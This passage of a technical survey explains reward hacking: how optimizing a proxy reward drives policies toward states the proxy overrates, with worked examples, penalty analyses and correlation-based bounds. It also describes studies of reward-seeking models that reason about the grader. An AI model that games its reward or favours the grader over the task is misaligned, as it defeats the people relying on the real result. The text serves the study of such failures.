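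Tien and colleagues also measured directly how a learned reward's error depends on the choice of states. They compared rewards learned from error-free preferences with rewards learned from noisy ones, using a distance between reward functions that weights states and actions by any chosen distribution. The rewards learned from noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than the error-free ones on the data used for reward learning, but further from it on the states that the trained policies reached.

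Some failures in the study have a different cause. In one version of the feeding task, the learned reward had no information about where the food was. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded in only 4% of attempts. The missing information was itself a defect, although a policy trained on the true reward also lacked this information and succeeded in 99% of attempts.

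### Reusing a learned reward

Many systems train the reward and the policy together. The policy produces new behaviour, people judge it, and the program updates the reward. Because the reward's training data comes from states that the policy currently visits, the policy may behave well even if the reward is wrong elsewhere. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested for such errors by freezing the finished reward and training a new policy on it from scratch.

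One test environment is a grid with two rooms joined by a small doorway. The true reward is for staying in the inside room. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the data contained little about the outside room, and the network sometimes assigned high rewards there for no reason. Some new policies did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the reward was the average of five separately trained networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original. The networks' accidental high values tend to fall in different places, so averaging shrinks them. The original policies performed about the same with one network or five, so watching them would not have revealed the difference.

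The other environment is HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure. McKinney and colleagues varied the original policy's total practice from one to eight million steps while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. The new policies got worse as the original policy practiced more and improved. With eight million steps, the comparisons came overwhelmingly from good running, and few showed how a figure gets from poor movement to good. A new policy starts with random movements, which this reward had been trained on least.

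In this case, the unfamiliar states were the clumsy movements a new policy makes at the start of training, before it has optimized anything. McKinney and colleagues propose the narrow data as a possible cause, not an established one. They found no significant effect of this kind in the grid environments.

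## How optimization moves a policy toward states the proxy overrates

A proxy's worst errors may be on state-action pairs that rarely occur under the reference policy. Training usually makes those pairs more common because it gives more weight to whatever scores high, and a pair can score high either because it is good or because the proxy overrates it. Training on the proxy alone reinforces both kinds equally.

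The effect is easiest to calculate for a single decision, where a policy simply gives each possible outcome a probability. Suppose that training maximizes the average proxy reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

E_π[R_proxy] − (1/β) KL(π‖π_ref)

The *KL divergence* KL(π‖π_ref) is the average logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref under the new policy π. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The number β measures how hard the training optimizes. Near β = 0 the penalty is so strong that the policy stays at the reference, and a larger β weakens the penalty. The best policy for a given β is

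π_β(a) = π_ref(a) exp(βR_proxy(a)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, solve this formula for π_ref and insert the result into the penalty. The objective becomes (1/β)[log Z − KL(π‖π_β)], which is largest when the last term is zero, at π = π_β.

Optimization therefore multiplies each outcome's share by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy reward. If two outcomes are equally good but the proxy overrates one of them by e, that outcome's factor is exp(βe) times as large as the other's. In the three-outcome example, the proxy overrates stopping by 11 minutes, or 110 kilometres per hour. At β = 0.1, this error alone makes stopping about 60,000 times as common as it would be under an accurate proxy.

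### The rate at which the true reward changes

When β rises slightly, each outcome's share changes by its current share times the amount by which its proxy reward exceeds the average. Multiplying these changes by the true reward and adding them up gives

d/dβ E_β[R_true] = E_β[R_true (R_proxy − E_β[R_proxy])] = Cov_β(R_proxy, R_true)

where the subscript β means that the averages use the current policy π_β. The covariance is the correlation times both standard deviations, so it has the same sign as the correlation. The true reward therefore rises as long as the two rewards still agree under the *current* policy, and it peaks where their covariance reaches zero.

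Replacing the true reward with the proxy in this identity shows that the average proxy reward changes at a rate equal to the proxy's variance. Variance is never negative, so the average proxy reward never falls, whatever happens to the true reward.

At β = 0 the current policy is the reference policy, so the designer could have measured the covariance. An r-correlated proxy therefore guarantees that the true reward improves at first, by r standard deviations for each standard deviation the proxy gains. The guarantee covers only that first step, because each later step depends on the covariance under a policy that didn't exist when the designer checked the proxy.

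### Common improvements first, the rare exploit later

The table shows how the three-outcome example changes as β increases. Speed is in kilometres per hour, and the true reward is minus the delay in minutes.

| β | Push in | Merge into a gap | Stop for good | Mean speed | True reward | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0.1% | 70.0 | −3.01 | 9.8 |
| 0.1 | 11.9% | 87.7% | 0.5% | 77.7 | −2.28 | 3.6 |
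| 0.2 | 1.8% | 96.8% | 1.4% | 79.8 | −2.18 | −0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 95.9% | 3.9% | 80.3 | −2.39 | −3.6 |
| 0.5 | under 0.01% | 77.1% | 22.9% | 82.3 | −4.29 | −17.7 |
| 1 | under 0.01% | 2.2% | 97.8% | 89.8 | −11.78 | −2.2 |

The true reward peaks at about −2.17, near β = 0.175. It falls back to the reference policy's level by β = 0.40 and drops below it at higher β.

The share of stopping grows fastest in proportion to its size from the start. Its speed is 20 above the average, compared with 10 for merging into a gap, so its proportional growth is initially twice as fast. But merging into a gap starts out 500 times as common, so it gains about 250 times as many percentage points. At first, optimization therefore mostly replaces pushing in with merging into a gap, and each replacement saves two minutes.

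That improvement ends at the peak, where the policy pushes in on only 3% of decisions. After that, the average speed can rise much further only if the policy stops where it would have merged into a gap, and each such replacement loses ten minutes. That loss is large enough that the true reward starts to fall when the policy stops in only 1.1% of decisions.

The proxy is a misleading guide to these changes. The mean speed's rate of increase drops from 100 at the start to less than 5 around β = 0.3, so the policy seems to have learned most of what it can. The rate then climbs again, to 25 near β = 0.62, as stopping becomes the main behaviour. A designer who ended training when the speed levelled off would have a better policy than the reference, but would miss a second burst of apparent progress, similar to the jump that Pan and colleagues found at a certain network size.

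Making the exploit rarer in the reference policy helps less than one might expect. The odds of stopping against merging into a gap are

(0.001 / 0.4995) × exp(10β)

and they are even at β = 0.62. If the reference policy stopped only once in a million moments, they would be even at β = 1.31. An exploit a thousand times rarer thus needs only about twice the β. In the meantime the policy does have more room to improve. The true reward peaks near β = 0.41 instead of 0.175, at almost exactly −2, the value for always merging into a gap.

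An outcome with a share of exactly zero would stay at zero under multiplication. This gives limited protection in practice, because neural networks typically turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which assigns every available action a positive probability, however tiny.

### Differences that the policy cannot control

The calculation so far assumes that the policy can choose freely among all three outcomes. The initial improvement can disappear in a different situation with the same numbers.

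Suppose traffic is heavy half the time and light half the time, regardless of what the car does. The car can only merge or stop for good. If it merges in heavy traffic, the average speed is 60 and the delay is 4 minutes. If it merges in light traffic, the average speed is 80 and the delay is 2 minutes. As before, stopping means an average speed of 90 and a delay of 12 minutes. The reference policy stops one time in a thousand, whatever the traffic.

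The reference data have the same speeds, delays and shares as before, so the correlation is again 0.94. But the true reward now falls from the first step:

| β | Stops in heavy traffic | Stops in light traffic | Mean speed | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 70.0 | −3.01 |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 0.3% | 70.3 | −3.09 |
| 0.2 | 28.8% | 0.7% | 74.4 | −4.19 |
| 0.3 | 89.0% | 2.0% | 83.5 | −6.66 |

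Almost all of the correlation comes from the traffic. Light traffic moves faster and has less delay, but the policy can't make the traffic lighter. Differences between heavy and light traffic contribute 9.98 to the covariance of 9.81, and differences between merging and stopping in the same traffic contribute −0.17. Only the second contribution affects training, so the true reward initially falls at a rate of 0.17 instead of rising at 9.81.

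The covariance identity still holds if we calculate the covariance within each situation and then average over the situations. An r-correlated proxy therefore guarantees an initial improvement only if the correlation comes from differences that the policy can bring about. For example, a program that grades exam answers might give high marks whenever the question is easy. Its marks would correlate with correctness across the whole exam, but they would not help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

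A designer can look for this problem by comparing different actions in the same situation. That requires data in which someone tried the alternatives, and data from ordinary behaviour may include few of them.

In a longer task, the comparison must also include what happens after each action. If the only randomness comes from the policy's choices, the formula for π_β applies to whole trajectories, with a trajectory's total proxy reward replacing the proxy reward of a single outcome. The relevant covariance is then between total proxy reward and total true reward across trajectories, which can differ from the correlation between the two rewards at individual steps.

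### How training differs from the formula

The number β describes the strength of a penalty, but it can also represent training time. Suppose a learning rule makes each outcome's share grow at a rate equal to its current share times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The policy at training time t is then exactly π_β with β = t. This rule is the *replicator equation*, which evolutionary game theory uses to model how successful strategies spread in a population.

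*Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) derives a similar equation for how a population of learning agents changes. Policies whose effective reward is above the current average become more common, and the others gradually disappear. The usual evolutionary models take each strategy's reward as an input, but in this theory the effective reward results from how the agents move and learn, so it isn't known beforehand.

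Other learning rules affect rare outcomes differently. Suppose that a policy has one adjustable score for each outcome, converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, and follows the plain gradient of the average proxy reward. Each score then changes at a rate equal to the outcome's current probability multiplied by the difference between its proxy reward and the average, so common outcomes get most of the adjustment. In the three-outcome example, the score for merging into a gap rises so quickly at first that both alternatives become less likely. By the time the probability of merging reaches 99%, the probability of stopping has fallen from 0.1% to about 0.02%.

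Stopping still has the highest speed, so the policy eventually settles on it if training uses exact averages and runs long enough. Real training estimates those averages from samples. If the policy stops in 0.02% of decisions, a batch of 1,000 independent decisions has an 82% chance of containing no stops, and training can't reinforce something that didn't happen. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, which examines how the starting policy affects later training, likewise lists "rich-get-richer dynamics" among its main ideas.

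The order of events in the example is therefore more reliable than the timing. Common improvements come before the rare exploit under both rules, but the exploit may appear much later than the formula implies, or not at all in a finite training run.

### Policies as points in a polytope

A driving policy can't set the share of each state-action pair independently, since a car can't be standing still without having braked first. Karwowski and colleagues treat a policy's list of shares, called its occupancy measure, as the coordinates of a point. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that always take the same action in a given state.

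With |S| states and |A| actions in each, the polytope lies in a space of |S| × (|A| − 1) dimensions. The three-outcome example has one state and three actions, so its polytope is a triangle with the corners "always push in", "always merge into a gap" and "always stop". The variant with heavy and light traffic has two states and two actions in each. Its polytope is a square because the policy sets one probability of stopping for each kind of traffic.

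Since the return is a linear function of the occupancy measure, a reward function corresponds to the direction in this space along which the return rises fastest. Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference between two rewards as the angle between their directions. They first project both directions onto the polytope's own space, which removes the parts of each reward that no policy can affect. In the variant with two kinds of traffic, this removes the advantage of light traffic from both rewards. The angle between the projected directions is 147°, so speed and true reward point in roughly opposite directions despite their correlation of 0.94.

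Karwowski and colleagues use the polytope to explain why the true reward can rise and then fall. They consider steepest ascent, which always moves in the permitted direction that raises the proxy fastest, and expect most training methods to follow roughly similar paths. From a starting point inside the polytope, the path first runs straight in the direction of the proxy. The true reward rises here if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°. When the path reaches the boundary, it has to turn and follow the face. If the new direction leads away from the true reward, the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising.

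A milder version of the three-outcome example shows the turn. In this version, stopping adds 3.5 minutes instead of 12, and all three outcomes start out equally likely. The angle between speed and true reward is then 65°.

| Point on the path | Push in | Merge into a gap | Stop for good | Mean speed | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 76.7 | −3.17 |
| Turn at the boundary | 0 | 40% | 60% | 86.0 | −2.90 |
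| End | 0 | 0 | 100% | 90.0 | −3.50 |

Until the turn, the path takes share from pushing in, which is the slowest outcome and has the longest delay. At the boundary, pushing in has no share left, so from there stopping can gain share only by taking it from merging into a gap. The peak in the earlier calculation had the same cause, but the KL penalty makes that path curve gradually where steepest ascent has a sharp corner.

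Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy reward rises less per unit of distance after each turn. The path therefore meets later boundaries at steeper angles, and they say this is why harder optimization makes a fall in true reward more likely. A smaller angle between the proxy and true rewards makes a fall less likely. To illustrate this, they trained policies on a true reward and two proxies in an environment with two states and two actions. For one proxy, the true reward rose and then fell. As the angle between the proxy and true rewards passes a critical value, the best policy for the proxy jumps from one corner of the polytope to another.

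A small angle and a high correlation under the reference policy are different requirements. For a single decision, the cosine of the angle is the correlation with every outcome weighted equally. With the original 12-minute delay, that correlation between speed and true reward is −0.62, so the angle is 128°. Steepest ascent from the reference policy would lower the true reward immediately, because it treats an extra percentage point of stopping the same as an extra point of merging. The KL penalty discourages multiplying a rare outcome's share many times over, which is why the true reward could rise first in the earlier calculation.

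### How often the true reward falls

The figure of 19.3% from Karwowski and colleagues, the share of experiments in which the true reward rose and then fell, depends on how they sampled their environments and rewards. They used four families of environments:

- square grids with 2 to 14 cells on each side, where the agent moves one cell at a time or waits
- grids with a cliff along one edge, with 2 to 9 cells on each side, where an agent next to the cliff slips half the time
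- random environments with 2 to 512 states and 2 to 4 actions, in which chance determines where each action leads
- branching trees with a depth of 2 to 9, where half of the branch ends finish the task and the other half lead back to the root

Karwowski and colleagues drew two reward functions at random for each environment and set between 10% and 90% of their values to zero. One served as the true reward, and the proxies were mixtures of both, from almost entirely the true reward to almost entirely the other. In large environments, two random rewards are nearly at right angles, so these mixtures cover a wide range of angles from the true reward. The researchers also varied the discount factor between 0.5 and 0.99 and increased the optimization in 27 steps, using two methods. This produced 30,400 data points.

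The researchers started from a policy that chooses its actions uniformly at random. Almost any sensible proxy can improve on that, but human drivers already avoid most bad manoeuvres, so there is less room for improvement. The researchers also counted every fall in the true reward, however small, that followed an initial rise. They did not count cases where the true reward fell from the beginning, as in the variant with two kinds of traffic.

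The 19.3% is therefore a frequency among randomly generated problems, not an estimate for proxies that people design. Deliberately chosen proxies should be better than random mixtures, but a strong optimizer may find exactly the states that designers forget. The effect doesn't require a specially constructed case, since it appears in simple environments with arbitrary rewards. Karwowski and colleagues found it to be less severe in agents that give most weight to immediate rewards.

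### Traits that spread during training

The covariance identity works for any quantity, including the frequency of a trait. Give each outcome a 1 if it has the trait and a 0 if it doesn't. If q is the trait's current share, it grows at the rate

q(1 − q) × (average proxy reward with the trait − average proxy reward without it)

Training can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't cause the higher reward. If cars that merge into gaps also tend to keep to the left of their lane, training for speed makes keeping left more common, at least while the policy produces both behaviors together.

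*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait of an AI model more or less common. The paper tests the framework on several models and training pipelines. It aims to identify which pressures favour misaligned traits, so that developers can address the cause. Karwowski and colleagues instead study what happens to the true reward when a policy follows the proxy. The true reward does not necessarily fall when a trait spreads, and it can also fall without the spread of any trait that an observer would have thought to track.

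An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, presents a simple model of one such trait, reward-seeking, in which an AI model habitually reasons about how to get reward and acts accordingly. As in the replicator equation, the trait spreads if it correlates with higher reward. The post adds two processes missing from the three-outcome example. First, a model gets better at whatever it does often, so the reward for a given kind of behaviour isn't fixed. Second, what a model learns in one training environment partly carries over to others.

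In a single environment, reward-seeking can take over if it starts with an advantage that the direct approach to the task doesn't make up quickly enough, or if it starts level and improves much faster. With many environments, it has a further advantage because thinking about the grader can help in all of them, while skill at one task may be of little use in the next. In the model, more varied training therefore lets reward-seeking win from a lower starting probability, which falls roughly in a straight line on logarithmic scales as variety increases. Under Apollo Research's framework, more varied training with the same amount of computing power should likewise favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

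When a policy is trained on a proxy, a shift it learns in one place can therefore affect its behaviour elsewhere. A policy that has learned to stop on one ramp may also begin to stop on ramps where stopping never raised the average speed. In a reply to a reader, the post's author says that a reward-seeking model might behave very badly or perfectly well outside its training situations, depending on what it takes the reward to be there.

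*Physics of RL* presents its model cautiously. The model sorts every attempt into just two kinds and assumes that skill at the task doesn't help a reward-seeker. The paper proposes experiments on language models in which researchers can set the starting advantage and measure how much carries over.

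## How far the visited states can shift, and how much true reward that can cost

In the three-outcome example, the car decides only once, so raising the probability of stopping by one percentage point raises how often it stops by one point. Most tasks involve many decisions in a row, so a policy can choose almost the same actions as the reference policy and still spend its time in very different states.

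Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, give the example of a car on a coastal road beside a cliff. A slightly higher probability of a sharp turn towards the edge hardly changes the car's actions, but a car that has gone over the edge stays there. Suppose the car makes the fatal turn with probability p at each step. By step t it has crashed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^t. Averaging this over all steps, with the discount factor γ as the weight, gives the share of time the car spends at the bottom of the cliff:

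γp / (1 − γ + γp)

With γ = 0.99, the shares are as follows.

| Probability of the fatal turn at each step | Share of time spent crashed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 100% | 99% |

The size of a change in actions is a poor guide to the size of the change in states. Raising the action's probability from 0.1% to 1% adds 41 percentage points, although the KL divergence between the two sets of action probabilities is only 0.014. Raising it from 10% to 100% adds only 8 points, although the KL divergence is 2.3, about 160 times as large.

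Laidlaw and colleagues point out another problem with comparing actions, which is that a policy learned from human data may act strangely in states the humans never reached. One unusual action can bring the car into such a state, and from then on, acting like the reference policy no longer means driving like a person.

### A little less insulin

Small changes to many actions can shift the visited states a long way, even if no single action is fatal. In the diabetes simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues use cost as the proxy and health as the true reward. Their reference policy is a network that imitates a conventional insulin controller. They compare it with a policy that has nearly the same distribution of doses but is more likely to give slightly less insulin, which saves money. Under that second policy, the patient's typical glucose levels are far outside the healthy range.

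Small shortfalls in dose accumulate because each dose acts on the glucose level that earlier doses left behind. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that every dose leaves glucose 2 milligrams per decilitre higher than the reference dose would have, and that the body removes 2% of any excess before the next dose. The excess then grows towards 100 milligrams per decilitre, where the amount removed equals the amount added. That would take a patient from the middle of the healthy range to well above it. If the reference doses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation ten times the reduction in dose, the KL divergence for a single dose is only 0.005, so someone who compared a handful of doses would not notice a difference.

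Training on cost without constraining the policy reduced the true reward from −72.6 thousand under the reference policy to −599.0 thousand. Training on the true reward raised it to −43.4 thousand.

### Four states where a penalty on actions fails

Laidlaw and colleagues use a four-state environment to prove that no penalty for departing from the reference policy's actions gives a general guarantee when subtracted from the proxy reward. The table below takes its names from the on-ramp example and uses a discount factor of 0.99 and a correlation of 0.9.

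| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Share of time, reference policy | Share of time, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | +1 | +1 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Traffic jam | −1 | −1 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Rolling on a ramp | +1 | −1 | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Stopped for good | −1 | +1 | 2.5% | 3.3% |

Each run begins in one of these states, and the car's actions on the open road or in the jam have no effect. On the ramp, the car either keeps rolling or stops for good. The reference policy stops with probability 1% at each step, so the car rolls for about 100 steps on average, which is also roughly the effective horizon set by the discount factor. The new policy stops with probability 2%, which halves the average rolling time.

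Both rewards average 0 under the reference policy. Under the new policy, the proxy rises to 0.0166 and the true reward falls to −0.0166. The KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities is 0.0039 for a car on the ramp and 0 elsewhere, so it averages 0.000065 over time. If a designer subtracts this average, multiplied by a penalty coefficient, from the proxy, the new policy still scores higher than the reference policy for any coefficient below about 250. With a coefficient of 1, the policy with the best penalized score differs much more from the reference policy and stops with a probability of about 85% at each step.

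Raising the coefficient reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. For a small change in the probability of stopping, the proxy gain is proportional to the change, while the KL divergence is proportional to the square of the change. The proxy gain therefore always exceeds the penalty for a small enough step in the wrong direction. Penalizing the square root of the KL divergence avoids this problem but fails in environments with longer horizons. If γ is 0.9999 and the probability of stopping rises from 0.01% to 0.02%, the proxy gain is almost the same as with the shorter horizon, but the average KL divergence is about a hundred times smaller.

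The general result covers every penalty that applies an increasing function, zero at zero, to an average divergence between action distributions, whether KL, chi-squared or another in the same family. For each such penalty and each correlation between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy beats the reference on the penalized proxy but earns less true reward. So if a designer chooses a penalty on actions without looking at the environment, a better penalized score doesn't guarantee that the true reward hasn't fallen.

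This doesn't mean that such penalties usually fail. The loss in the four-state environment is small, and it could never exceed 0.05 because a car is on the ramp only 5% of the time. The environment is also built so that the whole correlation between the proxy and true rewards comes from the open road and the jam, which the policy can't influence, while on the ramp the two rewards are exact opposites. The earlier example with heavy and light traffic had the same flaw.

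### One prompt, one response

Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that, in the usual way of training chatbots, every divergence computed from ratios of new to reference probabilities has the same value for actions as for occupancy measures. In this kind of training, the model receives a prompt, writes one response and gets a score. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action, so the share of a state-action pair is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the response given that prompt. Training doesn't change which prompts arrive, so the prompt's probability cancels in the ratio of the new share to the reference share, and only the ratio of response probabilities remains.

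One can also treat each token, a word or piece of a word, as a separate action. Small changes then do add up. If each of 500 tokens contributes a KL divergence of 0.01, the whole response has a divergence of 5. But a penalty that sums the contributions instead of averaging them counts the full 5. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the discounted sum of the token divergences equals the KL divergence between the occupancy measures. The proof requires a deterministic environment in which only one sequence of actions leads to each state. Text satisfies this because the state is everything written so far, which records every earlier choice.

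In other environments, the sum is an upper limit. The KL divergence between two policies' histories is the sum of their action divergences, since the environment's own probabilities are the same for both and cancel. Looking only at the current state and action, and ignoring how the policy got there, can't make the policies easier to tell apart. If K is the discounted average of the action divergences, it follows that

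KL(μ_π‖μ_ref) ≤ K / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the divergence between occupancy measures can thus be up to 100 times the average divergence between actions. In the four-state environment it is only about 44 times as large, because a stopped car is in the same state no matter when it stopped.

Laidlaw and colleagues expect that the equality will no longer hold for language models that have multi-turn conversations or use tools. In these settings, the next state also depends on what a person replies or what a program returns, and different sequences of actions can lead to the same result.

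### From a correlation to a limit on the loss

If the distance between occupancy measures is known, a correlation does limit how much true reward a policy can lose. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this in a few steps. Let z be the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, and t its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations under the reference policy:

z = [J(π,R_proxy) − J(π_ref,R_proxy)] / σ_proxy

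t = [J(π,R_true) − J(π_ref,R_true)] / σ_true

These are the new policy's averages of the standardized rewards Z_proxy and Z_true. Now subtract r times the standardized true reward from the standardized proxy:

D(s,a) = Z_proxy(s,a) − r Z_true(s,a)

Under the reference policy, D has a mean of zero. Its variance is 1 + r² − 2r × r = 1 − r², because both standardized rewards have a variance of 1 and their covariance is r. Under the new policy, D averages z − rt. Subtracting the reference average, which is zero, changes nothing:

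z − rt = Σ [μ_π(s,a) − μ_ref(s,a)] D(s,a)

The next step divides the first factor by √μ_ref and multiplies the second by it:

z − rt = Σ [(μ_π − μ_ref)/√μ_ref] × [√μ_ref D]

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together. The squares of the second factor add up to the variance of D, which is 1 − r². The squares of the first add up to

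χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ_ref)² / μ_ref

This is the *chi-squared divergence*. It also equals the new policy's average of the ratio μ_π/μ_ref, minus 1. Therefore z − rt is at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives

t ≥ (1/r) [z − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The true reward can fall below the reference level only if the second term in the bracket exceeds the first. A designer can estimate z and χ² without knowing the true reward of the new policy's behaviour. Estimating the correlation r requires true rewards only for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour.

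KL divergence could not replace χ² here. A pair with a share of one in a trillion can have a true reward a million standard deviations below the mean without violating any of the assumptions. If a policy shifts 0.1% of its time to that pair, its true reward can fall by 1,000 standard deviations. The KL divergence of that shift is only about 0.02, whereas √χ² is 1,000.

### Where there is no limit

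The proof divides by μ_ref, so it requires that the new policy visit only pairs that the reference policy also visits. If the new policy spends even a billionth of its time in any other pair, χ² is infinite and the inequality gives no useful bound. Liu and colleagues observed that the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward in those pairs either.

An estimate of r from a finite record is safe to use only with policies whose outcomes all appear in that record, and a designer can easily overlook this. If a record of the three-outcome example happens to contain no stops, the estimated r is 1. The inequality then reduces to t ≥ z, so every gain in speed seems to bring at least as large a gain in true reward. But the inequality doesn't apply to any policy that stops, because stopping has a share of zero in that record.

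### Why a weaker correlation does not help

A lower correlation reduces the guaranteed gain, even though it increases the factor 1/r, because the bracket shrinks faster than 1/r grows. For the three-outcome policy at β = 0.2, z is 0.975 and √χ² is 1.040. With the actual correlation of 0.94, the guaranteed gain is 0.67 standard deviations. If the correlation were 0.5, the guaranteed gain would be 0.15, and at 0.3 the inequality would allow a loss of up to 0.06.

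Laidlaw and colleagues derive a ceiling on the guarantee. Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the proxy alone shows that z can't exceed √χ², since a policy must change what it visits in order to change its average proxy reward. Inserting the largest possible z gives

guaranteed gain ≤ [(1 − √(1 − r²)) / r] × √χ²

The factor in front of √χ² is 0.63 when the correlation r is 0.9, 0.27 when r is 0.5, and 0.05 when r is 0.1. For very small r, it is close to r/2.

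### The worst true reward that fits the correlation

The inequality is safe but not exact, so the true reward may be unable to fall as far as it allows. Liu and colleagues calculate the exact worst case, the lowest return that the new policy can get from any true reward with the given mean, standard deviation and correlation. In standard deviations, the change in true reward is then

t_worst = rz − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − z²)

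They use Lagrange multipliers, a method for optimizing under constraints, but there is a shorter way to the same formula. Split the standardized true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder W:

Z_true = r Z_proxy + W

Under the reference policy, W has a mean of zero, a variance of 1 − r² and no correlation with the proxy. The new policy gains rz from the first part. Its average W depends on the ratio L = μ_π/μ_ref, which describes how its visits have shifted. The component of that shift proportional to Z_proxy doesn't affect the average of W, because W is uncorrelated with the proxy. Removing this component leaves L − 1 − zZ_proxy, whose mean square under the reference policy is χ² − z². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the loss from W is at most √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − z²).

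The loss reaches this limit if W is lowest exactly where L − 1 − zZ_proxy is highest. The worst true reward is therefore low for the pairs that the new policy visits more often than their proxy reward accounts for.

Liu and colleagues also had to show that their solution is the global minimum, because the set of allowed rewards isn't convex and the method might have stopped at a local minimum. Once the mean and the correlation are fixed, the remaining allowed rewards form a sphere. The return is a linear function on that sphere, so its only local minimum is the global one.

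### The same limit as an angle

To make the formula easier to read, let ρ = z/√χ², the correlation between the visit ratio L and the proxy reward under the reference policy. It is 1 if the policy has shifted its visits in proportion to the proxy, and near 0 if most of the shift has little to do with the proxy. Similarly, the true gain t divided by √χ² is the correlation between L and the true reward.

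A correlation is the cosine of an angle. If the proxy is at one angle from the true reward and the shift in visits is at another angle from the proxy, then the shift and the true reward can be apart by at most the sum of the two angles. The exact worst case is this sum. The true reward is certain to rise if the sum is below 90°, which means

ρ > √(1 − r²)

A proxy with a correlation of 0.9 requires ρ above 0.44. With a correlation of 0.3, ρ must be above 0.95, so the policy has to shift its visits almost exactly in proportion to the proxy.

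The inequality of Laidlaw and colleagues gives a positive guarantee under exactly the same condition, so both results identify the same policies as certain to beat the reference. They differ only in the size of the guaranteed gain or possible loss, which can still affect which policy looks best.

### Both limits in the three-outcome example

The table applies both results to the policies from the earlier calculation. The last three columns give the change in true reward, in minutes, relative to the reference policy.

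| β | χ² | ρ | Lower limit, Laidlaw and colleagues | Exact worst case, Liu and colleagues | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.996 | +0.56 | +0.72 | +0.72 |
| 0.2 | 1.08 | 0.94 | +0.69 | +0.83 | +0.83 |
| 0.3 | 2.33 | 0.68 | +0.57 | +0.62 | +0.62 |
| 0.5 | 52.7 | 0.17 | −1.32 | −1.28 | −1.28 |
| 1 | 955 | 0.06 | −9.20 | −8.77 | −8.77 |

At β = 0.2, most of the shift is between outcomes that are common under the reference policy, so the chi-squared divergence is small and a gain in true reward is certain. At β = 1, the policy stops in 98% of decisions, about 980 times as often as the reference policy, and stopping accounts for nearly all of the chi-squared divergence of 955. Speed has risen by only 2 standard deviations, far too little to offset a shift of that size. The guarantee requires ρ above 0.33, and ρ falls below this between β = 0.3 and β = 0.5.

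The exact worst case equals the actual change in every row because, with only three outcomes, the mean, the standard deviation and the correlation of 0.94 leave just two possible sets of true rewards. One is the actual set. In the other, the delays for pushing in and merging into a gap are 3.98 and 2.07 minutes, close to the actual delays, but stopping *saves* 9.9 minutes.

With thousands of states, there are many more compatible rewards, and the worst one may be nothing like the true reward. In the four-state environment, however, the formula gives −0.0166, which is the actual loss, so the true reward there is the worst that a correlation of 0.9 permits.

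### Improvements that the limits cannot confirm

A policy may improve the true reward without passing either test. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for every correlation between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy beats the reference policy on both the proxy and the true reward, but no policy gets a positive guarantee.

For a correlation of 0.25 between the proxy and the true reward, the construction has two states. The policy spends 80% of its time in one, where it can choose a good or a bad action. In the other, its choice makes no difference. The reference policy picks the good action three times out of four. Always picking it raises the true reward by 0.52 standard deviations and the proxy by 0.13. But a different true reward with the same correlation to the proxy would fall by 0.45 standard deviations after the same change, so the data can't rule out a loss. The looser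 inequality allows a loss of 1.48 standard deviations.

For every correlation, they also construct environments where a positive guarantee is possible and the policy with the highest guarantee is the best one for the true reward. The correlation alone therefore doesn't determine which case applies. Maximizing the guarantee protects against reward hacking, since keeping the reference policy gives a guarantee of exactly zero, but it may produce no improvement. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) found a related difficulty in small grid environments, where in many cases no weight on an occupancy penalty ranked a policy trained on the true reward above both the starting policy and a hacking one.

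### When the proxy's error is bounded

A designer who can limit the proxy's error in every state-action pair, including unfamiliar ones, doesn't need the correlation or the condition on visited states. Laidlaw and colleagues start their paper on occupancy measures with the simplest case, a true reward that always lies between 0 and 1. The returns of two policies can then differ by at most the sum of the absolute differences between their occupancy measures.

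*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the gap between proxy and true reward. If the proxy's error always lies within an interval of width M, moving from the reference policy to a new one changes the average error by at most

M √(KL/2)

where KL is the divergence of the new policy's behaviour from the reference. The proof has two steps. The average of a quantity with range M can change by at most M times the total variation distance, which is half the sum of absolute differences, and Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(KL/2). This refines the uniform limit on the error from earlier, which allowed the same loss however close the policy stayed to the reference.

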